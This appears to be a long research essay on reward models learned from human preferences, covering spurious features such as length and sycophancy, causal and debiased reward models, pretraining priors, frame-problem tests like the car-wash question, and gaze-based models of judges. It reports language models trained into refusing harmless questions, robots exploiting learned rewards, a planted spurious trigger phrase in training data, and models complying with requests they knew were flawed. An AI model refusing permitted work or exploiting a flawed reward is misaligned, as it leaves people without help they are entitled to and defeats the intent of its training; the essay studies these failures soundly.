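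Imperfect labels widened the gap between test accuracy and the robots' performance. The researchers simulated a judge who sometimes errs on close pairs, which made about 3% of the labels wrong. Test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the robots did far worse. On situations like those in the recordings, the feeding reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (a distance of 0.136 compared with 0.165). On situations that robots reached during training, it was farther away (0.164 compared with 0.130), so the worse reward would have scored better in a test on held-out recordings.

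### Changing one feature of an answer

Language models have no known true reward, so researchers need another way to find out what a reward model responds to. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. They studied five features: length, list formatting (which they call structure), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other so that side effects of rewriting would not be mistaken for effects of the feature.

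They made 100 pairs for each feature, collected three human judgments on each pair, and compared the majority choice with the scores of four public reward models. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The presence of a feature had a mean correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the models' choices. The models scored the longer version higher in 60% of the length pairs, while people preferred it in 34%. For jargon, the figures were 48% for the models and 21% for people.

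The human majority is an unreliable standard for some of these features. The reported agreement rates imply that all three annotators made the same choice on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs, after the researchers dropped ties and full splits. Three people flipping coins would all agree 25% of the time. No model could reliably agree with a majority that noisy. The evidence is better for jargon and vagueness, where annotators agreed more often and the models disagreed with them on more than half the pairs. However, three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs, because the questions required expertise.

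### How a mild imbalance becomes a strong preference

The researchers looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the models' training data and found modest imbalances. When only one of the two answers was a list, people had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry model turns them into leads of 0.64 and 0.18 points. In ordinary pairs, other differences between the answers easily outweigh 0.18 points. But if two answers differ only in jargon, a reward model that attributed the whole imbalance to jargon would always score the one with more jargon higher, even though people chose jargon only slightly more often than not.

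Reinforcement learning can amplify the lead further. The training objective described earlier, a score minus $\beta$ times a penalty for drifting from the original model, reaches its maximum when

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A lead of $\Delta r$ thus multiplies the odds of giving one answer instead of another by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer. A lead of 0.18 points then makes it choose the answer with jargon about 85% of the time, although only 54% of the judges preferred that answer. A lead of 0.64 makes it choose the list 99.8% of the time.

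An imbalance in the data doesn't show that a feature is spurious. People disliked jargon when it was the only difference, so in the training data it probably accompanied something else they liked, such as expertise. Lists had a larger imbalance than jargon, yet the reward models' choices differed from people's least often for lists, on roughly 15% of pairs. People liked lists even when little else changed. Distinguishing the two cases required new judgments on pairs that isolated the feature.

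### Adding the comparisons that were missing

In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues repeatedly collected comparisons of whatever the robot was currently doing, adding ten new recordings in each of 50 rounds. The robots still performed poorly, even though test error stayed very low. Optimists can argue that this kind of data should help, because these failures all involve situations the original data didn't cover, and a few labeled recordings of a spoon behind someone's head should teach a reward model that this is bad. Penalizing robots for straying from the original recordings didn't help either, because they learned to exploit the penalty.

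Choosing comparisons more carefully may work better. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid tasks with misleading correlations. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. When a recording ends with the agent standing at its goal, the water is also still, so a reward model may learn to reward still water. The agent could then earn that reward by stopping anywhere.

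Their method selects the recording whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about the reward, then collects comparisons until it can place that recording in a single ordered list. It had the highest average return on five of the six tasks. On a task with lava in the way, its average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary training. Each average came from only five runs, and the researchers call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong". The methods differed mostly in how often a run learned the spurious goal outright.

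Bharadwaj and colleagues created the missing comparisons artificially, an approach called counterfactual data augmentation. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. Further training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, mixed with some ordinary pairs for lists and jargon, reduced average disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. Nearly all the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 23 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.

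Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, although neither increase was statistically significant. The method makes such overcorrection likely because the option with the added feature always loses, so the new pairs push the feature's weight down even if people like it. Swapping a feature between two options, as Peng and colleagues do, instead pulls its weight toward zero.

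Accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, hardly changed. A developer could not have told from that score alone that the models' treatment of jargon and vagueness had improved, or that it had needed to.

### The need to name the features first

Somebody had to think of the five features before anyone could test or correct them. A reward model might depend just as heavily on a sixth feature, which pairs designed around the first five would reveal only by accident. Many newer methods share this limitation. *BiasReducer* (2026) adjusts the last layer of a reward model using predefined attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five style features, including character and paragraph counts.

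Knowing which feature a reward model misjudges also doesn't tell us whether the model overvalues or undervalues it. The chat reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favored long answers more than people did. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that standard reward models strongly penalized long answers to mathematics problems.

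Automatic searches can find candidate features that nobody listed. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search of RewardBench 2 that recovered the known effects of length and formatting, though neither was specified in advance. It also found that apologetic refusals almost always won on the safety questions. Refusing may well be the right response to those questions, so someone still had to decide whether this predictive feature was spurious.

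In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) test each candidate explanation on the reward model itself. They train a language model to propose features that explain why one answer outscored another. They then check that adding the proposed feature to the losing answer raises its score and that removing it from the winning answer lowers that answer's score. Even after training, fewer than half the explanations passed both tests.

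Researchers used 50 comparison pairs to identify six suspicious preferences in one reward model, including preferences for padding, repeating the user's details back and stating precise ranges of uncertainty. Correcting for these preferences raised the model's score on a test of resistance to such tricks from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from more data.

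The tests show which features affect the score, but not whether they should. A language model helped select candidate features that looked unrelated to quality, and the new training pairs relied on the original human labels to determine which answer was better. Telling whether a stated range of uncertainty is correct and useful, or padding the writer made up, requires knowledge of the subject that the reward model's scores can't provide.

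### Causal reward models

Other methods are designed to make the reward depend only on features that cause people's preferences, not on features that merely correlate with them. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes methods that weaken the influence of spurious features from those that strengthen the influence of relevant ones. The second kind don't need a list of spurious features, but they do need a way to identify the relevant ones.

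*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to name the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and to rewrite answers to be better or worse on one quality at a time. The researchers also match pairs of answers with an unrelated question and label each pair a tie. Neither answer addresses the new question, so remaining differences, such as length or polish, should not affect the reward. The ties are a clever way to discourage reliance on spurious features without having to identify them.

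The most successful version raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81% to 88%. On a second test, which alters the wording or format of answers without changing their meaning, the model outperformed its rivals on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. Its accuracy was still about 20% lower on the altered answers than on the originals, compared with 22% lower for the closest rival. The method also still requires the relevant features to be named, now by a language model. If the language model doesn't name drug interactions, none of the rewritten answers will train the reward model to check for them.

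Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that a learner can sometimes isolate the relevant features without a list of relevant or spurious ones. The learner compares judges and keeps only the features that all of them respond to. This requires that every judge use every relevant feature and that no spurious feature influence all the judges, along with some technical conditions. Suppose one judge responds to accuracy, drug safety and an assured tone, and another to accuracy, length and an assured tone. The method would wrongly discard safety and keep tone, because the judges share only accuracy and tone.

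Both conditions are hard to meet when judges are inattentive, because people tend to overlook the same things and respond to the same first impressions. The researchers acknowledge that a spurious feature shared by everyone would be indistinguishable from a relevant one. Their experiments cover only the easier case, where the developer already has a measure of the spurious feature.

Yang and colleagues offer a practical method that doesn't require a list. They divide a reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculate the score from only one. Training compresses that part so that it keeps little beyond what predicts people's choices. It also removes anything that predicts those choices from the other part.

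They tested it by planting a spurious feature. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones, then added it at random to 30% of the test answers. A standard reward model was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than when trained on clean data, while the new model was 1.7 points less accurate.

This is the best evidence so far that a learner can resist a spurious feature nobody has named, but the training objective doesn't explain why the method worked. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer won 94% of the time, so a component designed to keep whatever predicts choices should have kept the phrase. Compression may favor features that predict choices more broadly, in which case the method would work less well against something like an assured tone, which can influence judges on almost any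 subject.

### Testing what a reward model teaches

In the same experiments, two reward models with similar accuracy had very different effects on the language models trained with them. Yang and colleagues compared their model with InfoRM, an earlier method that also compresses the representation but doesn't divide it. On mathematics problems from unfamiliar datasets, InfoRM chose the better answer 82.5% of the time and a standard reward model 83.0%. Language models trained on the standard reward solved 83.1% of the problems, while those trained on InfoRM's reward solved 49.9%, down from 80.0% before training.

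*RewardBench 2* (2025) found a similar limit on its own scores. The scores roughly indicated which reward models would train language models poorly, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve a language model at all when the two had been trained from different base models. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) cites work that recommends judging reward models partly by how good the resulting systems are.

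One improvement is to measure accuracy on answers from the system being trained, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) does alongside accuracy on an existing dataset. The paper also measures how much the scores vary across those answers, which matters because accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores. Dividing every score by 1,000 wouldn't change accuracy, but it would shrink a gap of 2 points to 0.002. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, training would then raise the odds of the better answer over the worse one by only 2%.

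Accuracy on the system's early answers can't show what the system will do later, when training has pushed it toward unusual answers. A better test would be to train a system on the reward model and check whether its new answers had really improved. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* could check this against a known reward. For chatbots, an easier substitute is to score the answers with a second reward model. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes language models that learned to refuse harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, but a second one gave them negative scores.

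The second model may have learned from judges with the same blind spots, however, so agreement between the two models is weak evidence that the answers are good. People could compare the system's answers from before and after training, as well as pairs of answers that differ only in a feature that has become much more common. These judges would need more time and information than the people who supplied the labels. On the warfarin question, a pharmacist could tell the developer that the highly rated answer was dangerous.

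## Do pretrained language models supply the missing sense of relevance?

A reward model can draw on what was learned before it saw any comparison labels, much as a pharmacist knows about warfarin from years of study. Developers usually build a chatbot's reward model from a language model already trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They replace the part that outputs word probabilities with one that outputs a single score, then fit the network to the comparison labels.

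Optimists can argue that this earlier stage, called pretraining, supplies most of the missing sense of relevance. The writer of a drug leaflet or a restaurant review had to decide what was worth mentioning, and a network can't predict such text well without picking up on those decisions. The labels then only have to indicate which of the concepts people already use, such as accuracy and politeness, matter.

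### A prior that breaks ties

In the earlier example where the more accurate answer was always longer, the labels determined only that the weights on accuracy and length add up to 2. Pretraining can settle the rest. Suppose it leaves the network with a weight of $a$ on accuracy and $b$ on length before the network sees any labels. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at $a-b$ while their sum moves to 2. The final weights are

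$$w_{\text{acc}}=1+\frac{a-b}{2},\qquad w_{\text{len}}=1-\frac{a-b}{2},$$

and the log-odds of choosing a short accurate answer over a long inaccurate one are $w_{\text{acc}}-w_{\text{len}}=a-b$.

| Starting weights (accuracy, length) | Final weights | Predicted share choosing the short accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 73% |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 50% |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 27% |

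All three learners fit the same labels perfectly, and they disagree about the new pair only because they started with different weights. The starting weights act as a Bayesian prior, which favors some reward functions over others that fit the labels equally well. Real networks are far more complicated, but *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a reward model's scores away from the labeled data are always an extrapolation.

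A good prior also reduces the number of labels the learner needs. Identifying a feature with prior probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits of evidence, and each label provides at most one bit. If pretraining gives the right feature a probability of one in eight, three perfectly informative labels could be enough. If it gives the right feature a probability of one in a million, the learner needs about 20 labels, twice as many as it would with 1,000 equally likely candidates and no pretraining.

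Research on grammar shows that when training data fit two rules equally well, networks can learn the one people use. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe an experiment in which networks learned only from sentences where the verb came right next to its subject. Such sentences fit both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. The rules differ for a phrase like "the keys to the cabinet", which needs "are" although the nearest noun is singular. The networks still made the verb agree with its subject when many words separated the two.

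That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that networks always learn the rule a person would choose. Millière and Buckner also discuss a network that learned the board game Othello from records of moves. It developed an internal map of the board, but later work suggested that the network relied on many local, sometimes conflicting rules instead of one consistent method.

### What attention computes

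Current language models use a network design called the transformer, whose central operation is called attention. The network represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. From this list it computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update token $i$, it compares that token's query with the key of every token $j$ it can draw on, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the values:

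$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_l e^{q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d}},\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. Millière and Buckner's example is "The student chose the class because it was easy". Suppose that for the token "it", the exponent is 3 for "class", 1 for "student" and 0 for the other five tokens up to that point. "Class" then gets 72% of the weight and "student" 10%, so the updated representation of "it" mostly reflects the class. Each layer of the network does this many times in parallel.

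Transformer attention has little in common with human attention. Radiologists who concentrate on lung nodules may miss a breast mass, but a transformer computes a weight for every token available to it, even if that weight is close to zero. A large weight also doesn't prove that the network "noticed" something, since the output depends on many other weights and layers.

Attention makes searching the input easy. With 10,000 tokens, each parallel operation compares about 50 million pairs, which modern hardware handles quickly. But attention only weighs tokens already in the input, so it can't by itself solve Fodor's problem of recognizing that something nobody mentioned is relevant.

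The rest of the network can add facts from training that the input leaves out. For example, the word "warfarin" can activate information about bleeding even if "bleeding" appears nowhere in the conversation. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives attention more text to work on. Millière and Buckner report that this lets models solve problems they could not solve in a single pass, although the written reasoning can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the answer is right.

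### Two philosophical responses

Some philosophers had already argued that relevance problems arise for neural networks as well as for rule-based programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a more hopeful proposal by Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars. They suggested that the brain has many specialist processes working in parallel, and that each selects relevant information for a shared workspace, so no central process has to do this for all of them. A transformer's parallel attention operations look somewhat similar, but philosophers who study machine consciousness generally think transformers lack such a workspace.

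*Machines of Meaning* (2024) is sceptical. It describes a "prediction frame problem", in which there is no advance limit on what information a system may need to handle language, but a language model is confined to its training data and can't keep learning as the world changes. The earlier example of a restaurant that closed last week illustrates this objection. A web search would help, but the model would still have to determine that it should check whether the restaurant was open.

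Millière and Buckner warn against settling such questions from a model's design alone. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict tokens therefore does nothing else. A training objective doesn't fully describe what a system ends up doing, and later training gives models other functions. They recommend controlled experiments on trained models, since a model can succeed by exploiting a shallow pattern or fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

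### A frame-problem test for language models

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) tried to test the relevance problem directly on 13 language models, counting a compressed version of one model separately. In the prompt, the model was a city guide and was given ten facts, including a broken-down car, children playing, delayed trains, mimosa in bloom and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. A user wanted to go to the library. The model had to suggest a route and separate the facts that mattered for it from those it could ignore. It then had to revise the plan after learning that the path near the café was closed and that the user wanted to take a train to a museum afterward, which made the train delays relevant.

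Each model answered the same prompt five times, with no examples. ChatGPT-4o graded the answers out of 60 on six criteria, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to changes. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, ChatGPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The two best small open models averaged about 28, and the other seven averaged 19 or less. Oka concludes that some models are beginning to give substantial answers to the problem.

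The test shows that good models from early 2025 could sort a list sensibly, but they didn't have to come up with the candidates themselves. A human guide might wonder whether the library was open, which was not among the ten facts. The scores also depend on more than a sense of relevance. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.4, and a version with the same pretraining that was also trained to follow instructions averaged 27.8, so much of the difference must come from how well each version handled the request. ChatGPT-4o was the only grader and also one of the models tested. It scored o3 above itself, so it didn't blatantly favor its own answers, but Oka did not compare its grades with human ones.

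Repeating one prompt also gives little information about other situations. Four of the small models produced the same answer all five times, so their five trials gave no more information than one. *ProRAC* (2025) tested a different ability, keeping track of what actions change. It reports that language models sometimes lost track of objects or overlooked indirect effects, much as the tea-making robot might forget the spoon in the cup.

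### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, people on social media began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to get their car washed. Many recommended walking, although the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) calls this a modern example of the frame problem, because the question never mentions where the car is. A structured reasoning prompt raised one model's success rate from 0% to 85%. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same technique succeeded every time in a ten-line prompt but at most 30% of the time inside a 60-line one. A model's answers to a single wording of a prompt are therefore weak evidence about what it can do.

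A correct answer can also mislead, because a model that always recommends driving gets the car-wash question right without considering the car. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the unstated requirement. One edit changes "couch" to "lamp", which is light enough to carry. Human raters confirmed that each edit reversed the better choice. The table shows how often the raters and some of the models chose the action that the requirement calls for.

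| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

The best models rarely missed an unstated requirement, and DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished the two versions about as well as people did. The human score is somewhat inflated, because the same ratings determined which questions to keep. All ten models applied a requirement that was absent more often than they missed one that was present. A sense of relevance includes ignoring considerations that don't apply, and most of the models were worse at this than the raters.

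The ten models still had difficulty with requirements that something be physically present, acting on them 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of requirement. Asked whether someone should walk or drive across the street to have new tires fitted to their car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. Part of the reason may be that people seldom write down what everyone knows, so text may contain few reminders that a car has to be at the car wash.

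Li and colleagues also looked at how seven open models combined distance with the need for the car. They varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. If $s(d)$ is the log-odds of recommending walking at distance $d$, the results roughly followed

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d)\approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d)+\delta,$$

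with a negative $\delta$ for each model. The need for the car shifted the models toward driving by about the same amount at every distance, when it should have ruled out walking altogether. Six of the seven still recommended walking at 100 meters. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving because it had only a weak preference for walking in the first place. At 10 meters its log-odds of walking for coffee were 0.9, and an average shift of −2.5 was enough to reverse that.

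A reward that is a weighted sum of features has the same structure, so enough length or assurance can outweigh even a large weight on safety. A system can therefore have the right concept and weight it in the right direction, but still treat a strict requirement as one consideration among many.

### Recognizing a problem and acting on it

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether models notice a flaw in a request and whether they comply anyway. They wrote 1,145 requests that can't work as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the flaw with numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized the flaw and declined to comply 54.8% of the time, and recognized it but complied anyway 13.5% of the time. For GLM-5.1, the figures were 27.1% and 44.0%. When GLM-5.1 recognized a flaw, it therefore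 complied about 62% of the time, compared with about 20% for Claude Opus 4.7.

The researchers then took cases in which four models had recognized the flaw but complied, and asked them about the underlying fact without the original task. Every model now answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence that missing knowledge didn't cause those failures. It is weaker evidence about the requests where a model never mentioned the flaw, which made up 31% of the total even for Claude Opus 4.7.

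Wu and colleagues report that a short instruction to check whether a task is feasible greatly improved the results. But every request in their test was impossible, so a model that objected to everything would have scored perfectly. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models with their paired questions, and only one of the 12 combinations significantly improved a model's ability to tell the two versions apart. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions made it apply requirements that were absent more often, with almost no gain where the requirements were real.

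These failure rates don't measure how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept requests that a model had already gotten wrong. They also don't show what today's best models can do, because both studies tested models available by July 2026. Newer versions were already improving. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the flaw about ten percentage points more often than 4.6, and GPT-5.5 about four points more often than 5.4. Current models can bring up relevant but unmentioned facts in a very wide range of situations, but it is still uncertain how reliably they give those facts the right weight.

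### The same labels with different base models

If pretraining breaks ties, two reward models trained on the same labels from different starting points should score answers differently where the labels provide little guidance. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found such differences. They had ten leading reward models, each built from either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had built a reward model from each family using the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

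The pattern held across 54 versions of the question. Reward models built from Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than those built from Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. When the question asked for the worst thing, the differences reversed. The original language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to these words, even before they were trained to follow instructions.

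Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same labels and settings for both. With 77,000 labels, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Offsetting the difference on these two groups of words took roughly 100,000 labels from a larger collection. That was not enough for a third family, Qwen, whose reward models favored relationship words even more strongly than Gemma's.

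One-word answers are an unusual test, and the study covered only a few kinds of value. Still, the results support half of the optimistic argument, because pretraining gave both reward models concepts of ordinary things people care about, such as love and freedom. They weaken the other half, because pretraining also gave the models different priorities, which nobody had chosen by labeling answers. Ordinary comparisons rarely require a choice between love and freedom, so the labels could correct these priorities only indirectly.

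Other studies find lasting effects of the starting model. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the choice of base model and pretraining data had persistent effects on how language models balance competing values, compared with feedback data or training method. *RewardBench 2* reports that reward models slightly favor text written by their own base model, even after accounting for where their labels came from.

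Some of this prior comes from training on example answers rather than from raw text. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from many starting points on the same human preference data. The reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B straight after pretraining scored 93.9% on ordinary chat questions but only 64.7% on safety questions. The one built on a version that had also learned from example answers scored 95.3% and 84.9%. Those examples evidently taught the model much of what it needed to judge safety, including how an assistant should respond.

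### When labels override the prior

Pretraining offers less protection when the judges share a blind spot, because the labels then point clearly in the wrong direction and there is no tie to break. Suppose pretraining leads a reward model to expect log-odds of 2 in favor of paracetamol for someone taking warfarin, with a standard deviation of 1. Then it receives $n$ labels on questions like this, and 65% of them favor the confident ibuprofen answer, which corresponds to log-odds of −0.62. Treating both sources of evidence as approximately normal, the combined estimate is

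$$\frac{2-0.62\times 0.2275\,n}{1+0.2275\,n},$$

where 0.2275 is $0.65\times0.35$, the precision that each label adds. After ten labels the estimate is about 0.2, so the reward model still slightly favors paracetamol. It changes sign after about 14 labels, and after 100 it is −0.5. The language model that the developer started with might still give the correct warning if someone asked it directly about taking the two drugs together.

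## Do gaze, response time and stated reasons show what a judgment rested on?

Labels can override a reward model's sound prior because they don't show when the judges overlooked something. Xing proved that no number of labels can separate how much better one answer is from how well the judges could tell. A second measurement could help if it depended on value and attention in a different way than labels do. The obvious candidates are where the judges looked, how long they took, and what reasons they gave.

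### A model of looking and choosing

The attentional drift-diffusion model, which Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) set out in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, treats a decision as a running tally. The tally starts at zero and changes every millisecond. The person chooses the left option if it reaches +1 and the right option if it reaches −1. It changes by

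$$d\,(r_L-\theta r_R)+\varepsilon_t \quad\text{while they look left,}\qquad d\,(\theta r_L-r_R)+\varepsilon_t \quad\text{while they look right.}$$

Here $r_L$ and $r_R$ are the values of the two options, $d$ sets the speed, $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise, and $\theta$ is the weight on the option the person isn't looking at. If $\theta$ is 1, gaze makes no difference.

Krajbich and colleagues asked 39 hungry students to rate 70 snacks and then choose one from each of 100 pairs while a camera tracked their eyes. In the best-fitting model, $\theta=0.3$, so a snack counted for 30% of its value while the student wasn't looking at it. Fitting each student separately gave a higher average of 0.52, and 35 of the 39 students had a $\theta$ below 1.

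The fitted numbers give a simple approximation. Suppose a person's eyes switch quickly between two snacks and spend a share $f$ of the time on the left one. The standard formula for a random walk between two barriers then gives log-odds of choosing left of about

$$0.65\,(r_L-r_R)+0.7\,\big(f-\tfrac12\big)(r_L+r_R).$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry model. The second term acts like one of Xing's defaults, except that it depends on gaze. If both snacks are rated 5 and the left one gets 60% of the looking time, the log-odds are 0.7 and the person picks it 67% of the time. If the left snack is rated 4 but gets 70% of the looking time, the person still picks it 65% of the time.

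In this model, gaze shapes a preference as well as revealing it. The students looked left first 74% of the time, whichever snack was better, and those who looked left first more often also tended to choose the left snack more often. Similarly, a table or a bold heading in a chatbot's answer might draw a judge's gaze and make the judge more likely to vote for that answer, without making the answer better.

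### Whether looking causes choosing

Krajbich and colleagues warn that their data alone don't establish that looking affects choice, but other experiments provide more direct evidence. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, manipulated people's attention and found that their choices shifted as the model predicts. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex*, a brain-imaging study, found that gaze amplified the signals that track accumulated value.

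But people also look at things because they already like them. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021, *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*) calculate that a sensible chooser should look at options whose estimated value is both high and uncertain. This accounts reasonably well for where people look.

A reanalysis by Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, found that two of the model's predictions fail. The first is that gaze matters more when both options are good, as the factor $r_L+r_R$ implies. In four sets of food choices, the link between the last look and the choice did not grow with the snacks' total value. The second is that people who choose the snack they had rated lower should usually have looked at it for unusually long. The data showed no significant sign of this either.

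Zylberberg and colleagues propose that much of the link between gaze and choice arises after the decision. A person settles on a snack, their eyes move to it, and their slower hand then presses the key. The last look would therefore usually land on the chosen snack even if looking had no influence on the choice. This also explains why people's gaze continued to shift toward the chosen snack after they had pressed the key. It doesn't explain why a longer first look made people more likely to choose that snack even when they then looked at the other one. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that gaze probably reflects both the decision and its aftermath.

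A developer therefore can't correct a label by measuring $f$ and subtracting the second term of the formula. Some of the looking time counted in $f$ would result from the choice, so subtracting it would remove part of the preference along with the bias.

### Eye-tracking during labeling

Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, tracked people's eyes during a task much like ordinary preference labeling. Thirty people each saw 60 prompts, with two AI-generated images per prompt. For each pair, they chose the image they preferred, then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The researchers tested how well different measurements predicted the choice, and whether those measurements could distinguish high confidence from the other two levels.

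| Prediction | Measurement used | Accuracy | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which image the person chose | Last fixation only | 76% | 50% |
| | All gaze measurements | 75% | 50% |
| | All except the last fixation | 68% | 50% |
| Whether confidence was high | Number of switches between images | 66% | 55% |
| | All gaze measurements | 62% | 55% |
| | Response time | 58% | 55% |

The location of the last fixation (a pause of the eyes on one spot) predicted the choice best, as would be expected if people look at the image they have already chosen. This prediction is of little use to a developer, because the label already records the choice.

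The 68% may be weaker evidence than it seems that a preference shows in people's gaze before the end, because it leaves out where the last fixation fell but apparently still includes how long it lasted. People looked at the image they chose for an average of 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13 seconds. In the final second, the chosen image's share of their gaze rose from about half to about 80%. If they spent 60% of that second looking at the images, this late shift alone would produce a difference of about 0.18 seconds, enough to account for the whole gap.

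Gaze was also related to confidence, which the label doesn't record. People switched their gaze between the images 0.38 times per second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times when it was high, so the extra switching wasn't just a result of taking longer. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest giving confident judgments more weight when training a reward model, or sending uncertain ones for a second review.

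The second review seems safer than the extra weight. Low confidence helps to identify guesses, but a judge who has never heard of the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen has no reason to hesitate. Suppose 65% of judges confidently choose ibuprofen, the wrong answer, and the other 35% hesitantly choose paracetamol. Halving the weight of the hesitant labels would raise ibuprofen's share of the total weight from 65% to 79%.

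The study also couldn't show what people were responding to. The researchers analyzed how long people looked at each image, but not whether they looked at a distorted hand or at the object named in the prompt, so two people with the same viewing times could have chosen for different reasons.

### Response times

People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. In the snack experiment, choices were about 0.2 seconds faster for each extra point of difference between the ratings. Response times are also easy to collect, since labeling software can record them without a camera.

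Xing measured how much these signals add, using data from Tavares and colleagues in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known, unlike the difference in quality between two poems. One choice label carried 0.33 bits about the signed difference (which bar was better and by how much), but only 0.0001 bits about its size alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

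Each response time gives 0.035 bits of information about the size of a difference, so a developer would need at least 29 of them to learn one bit. The most sensitive person's choices responded about six times as strongly to the same difference as the least sensitive person's.

Xing argues that response times could help distinguish pairs that are close from pairs whose difference is hidden. Whether they can depends on why judges miss the difference. In a drift-diffusion model without gaze, suppose the tally drifts toward the better answer at a rate $v$ per second, the judge stops when it reaches $+a$ or $-a$, and the noise has a variance of 1 per second. The log-odds of choosing the better answer are then $2av$, and the average decision time is

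$$\frac{a}{v}\tanh(av).$$

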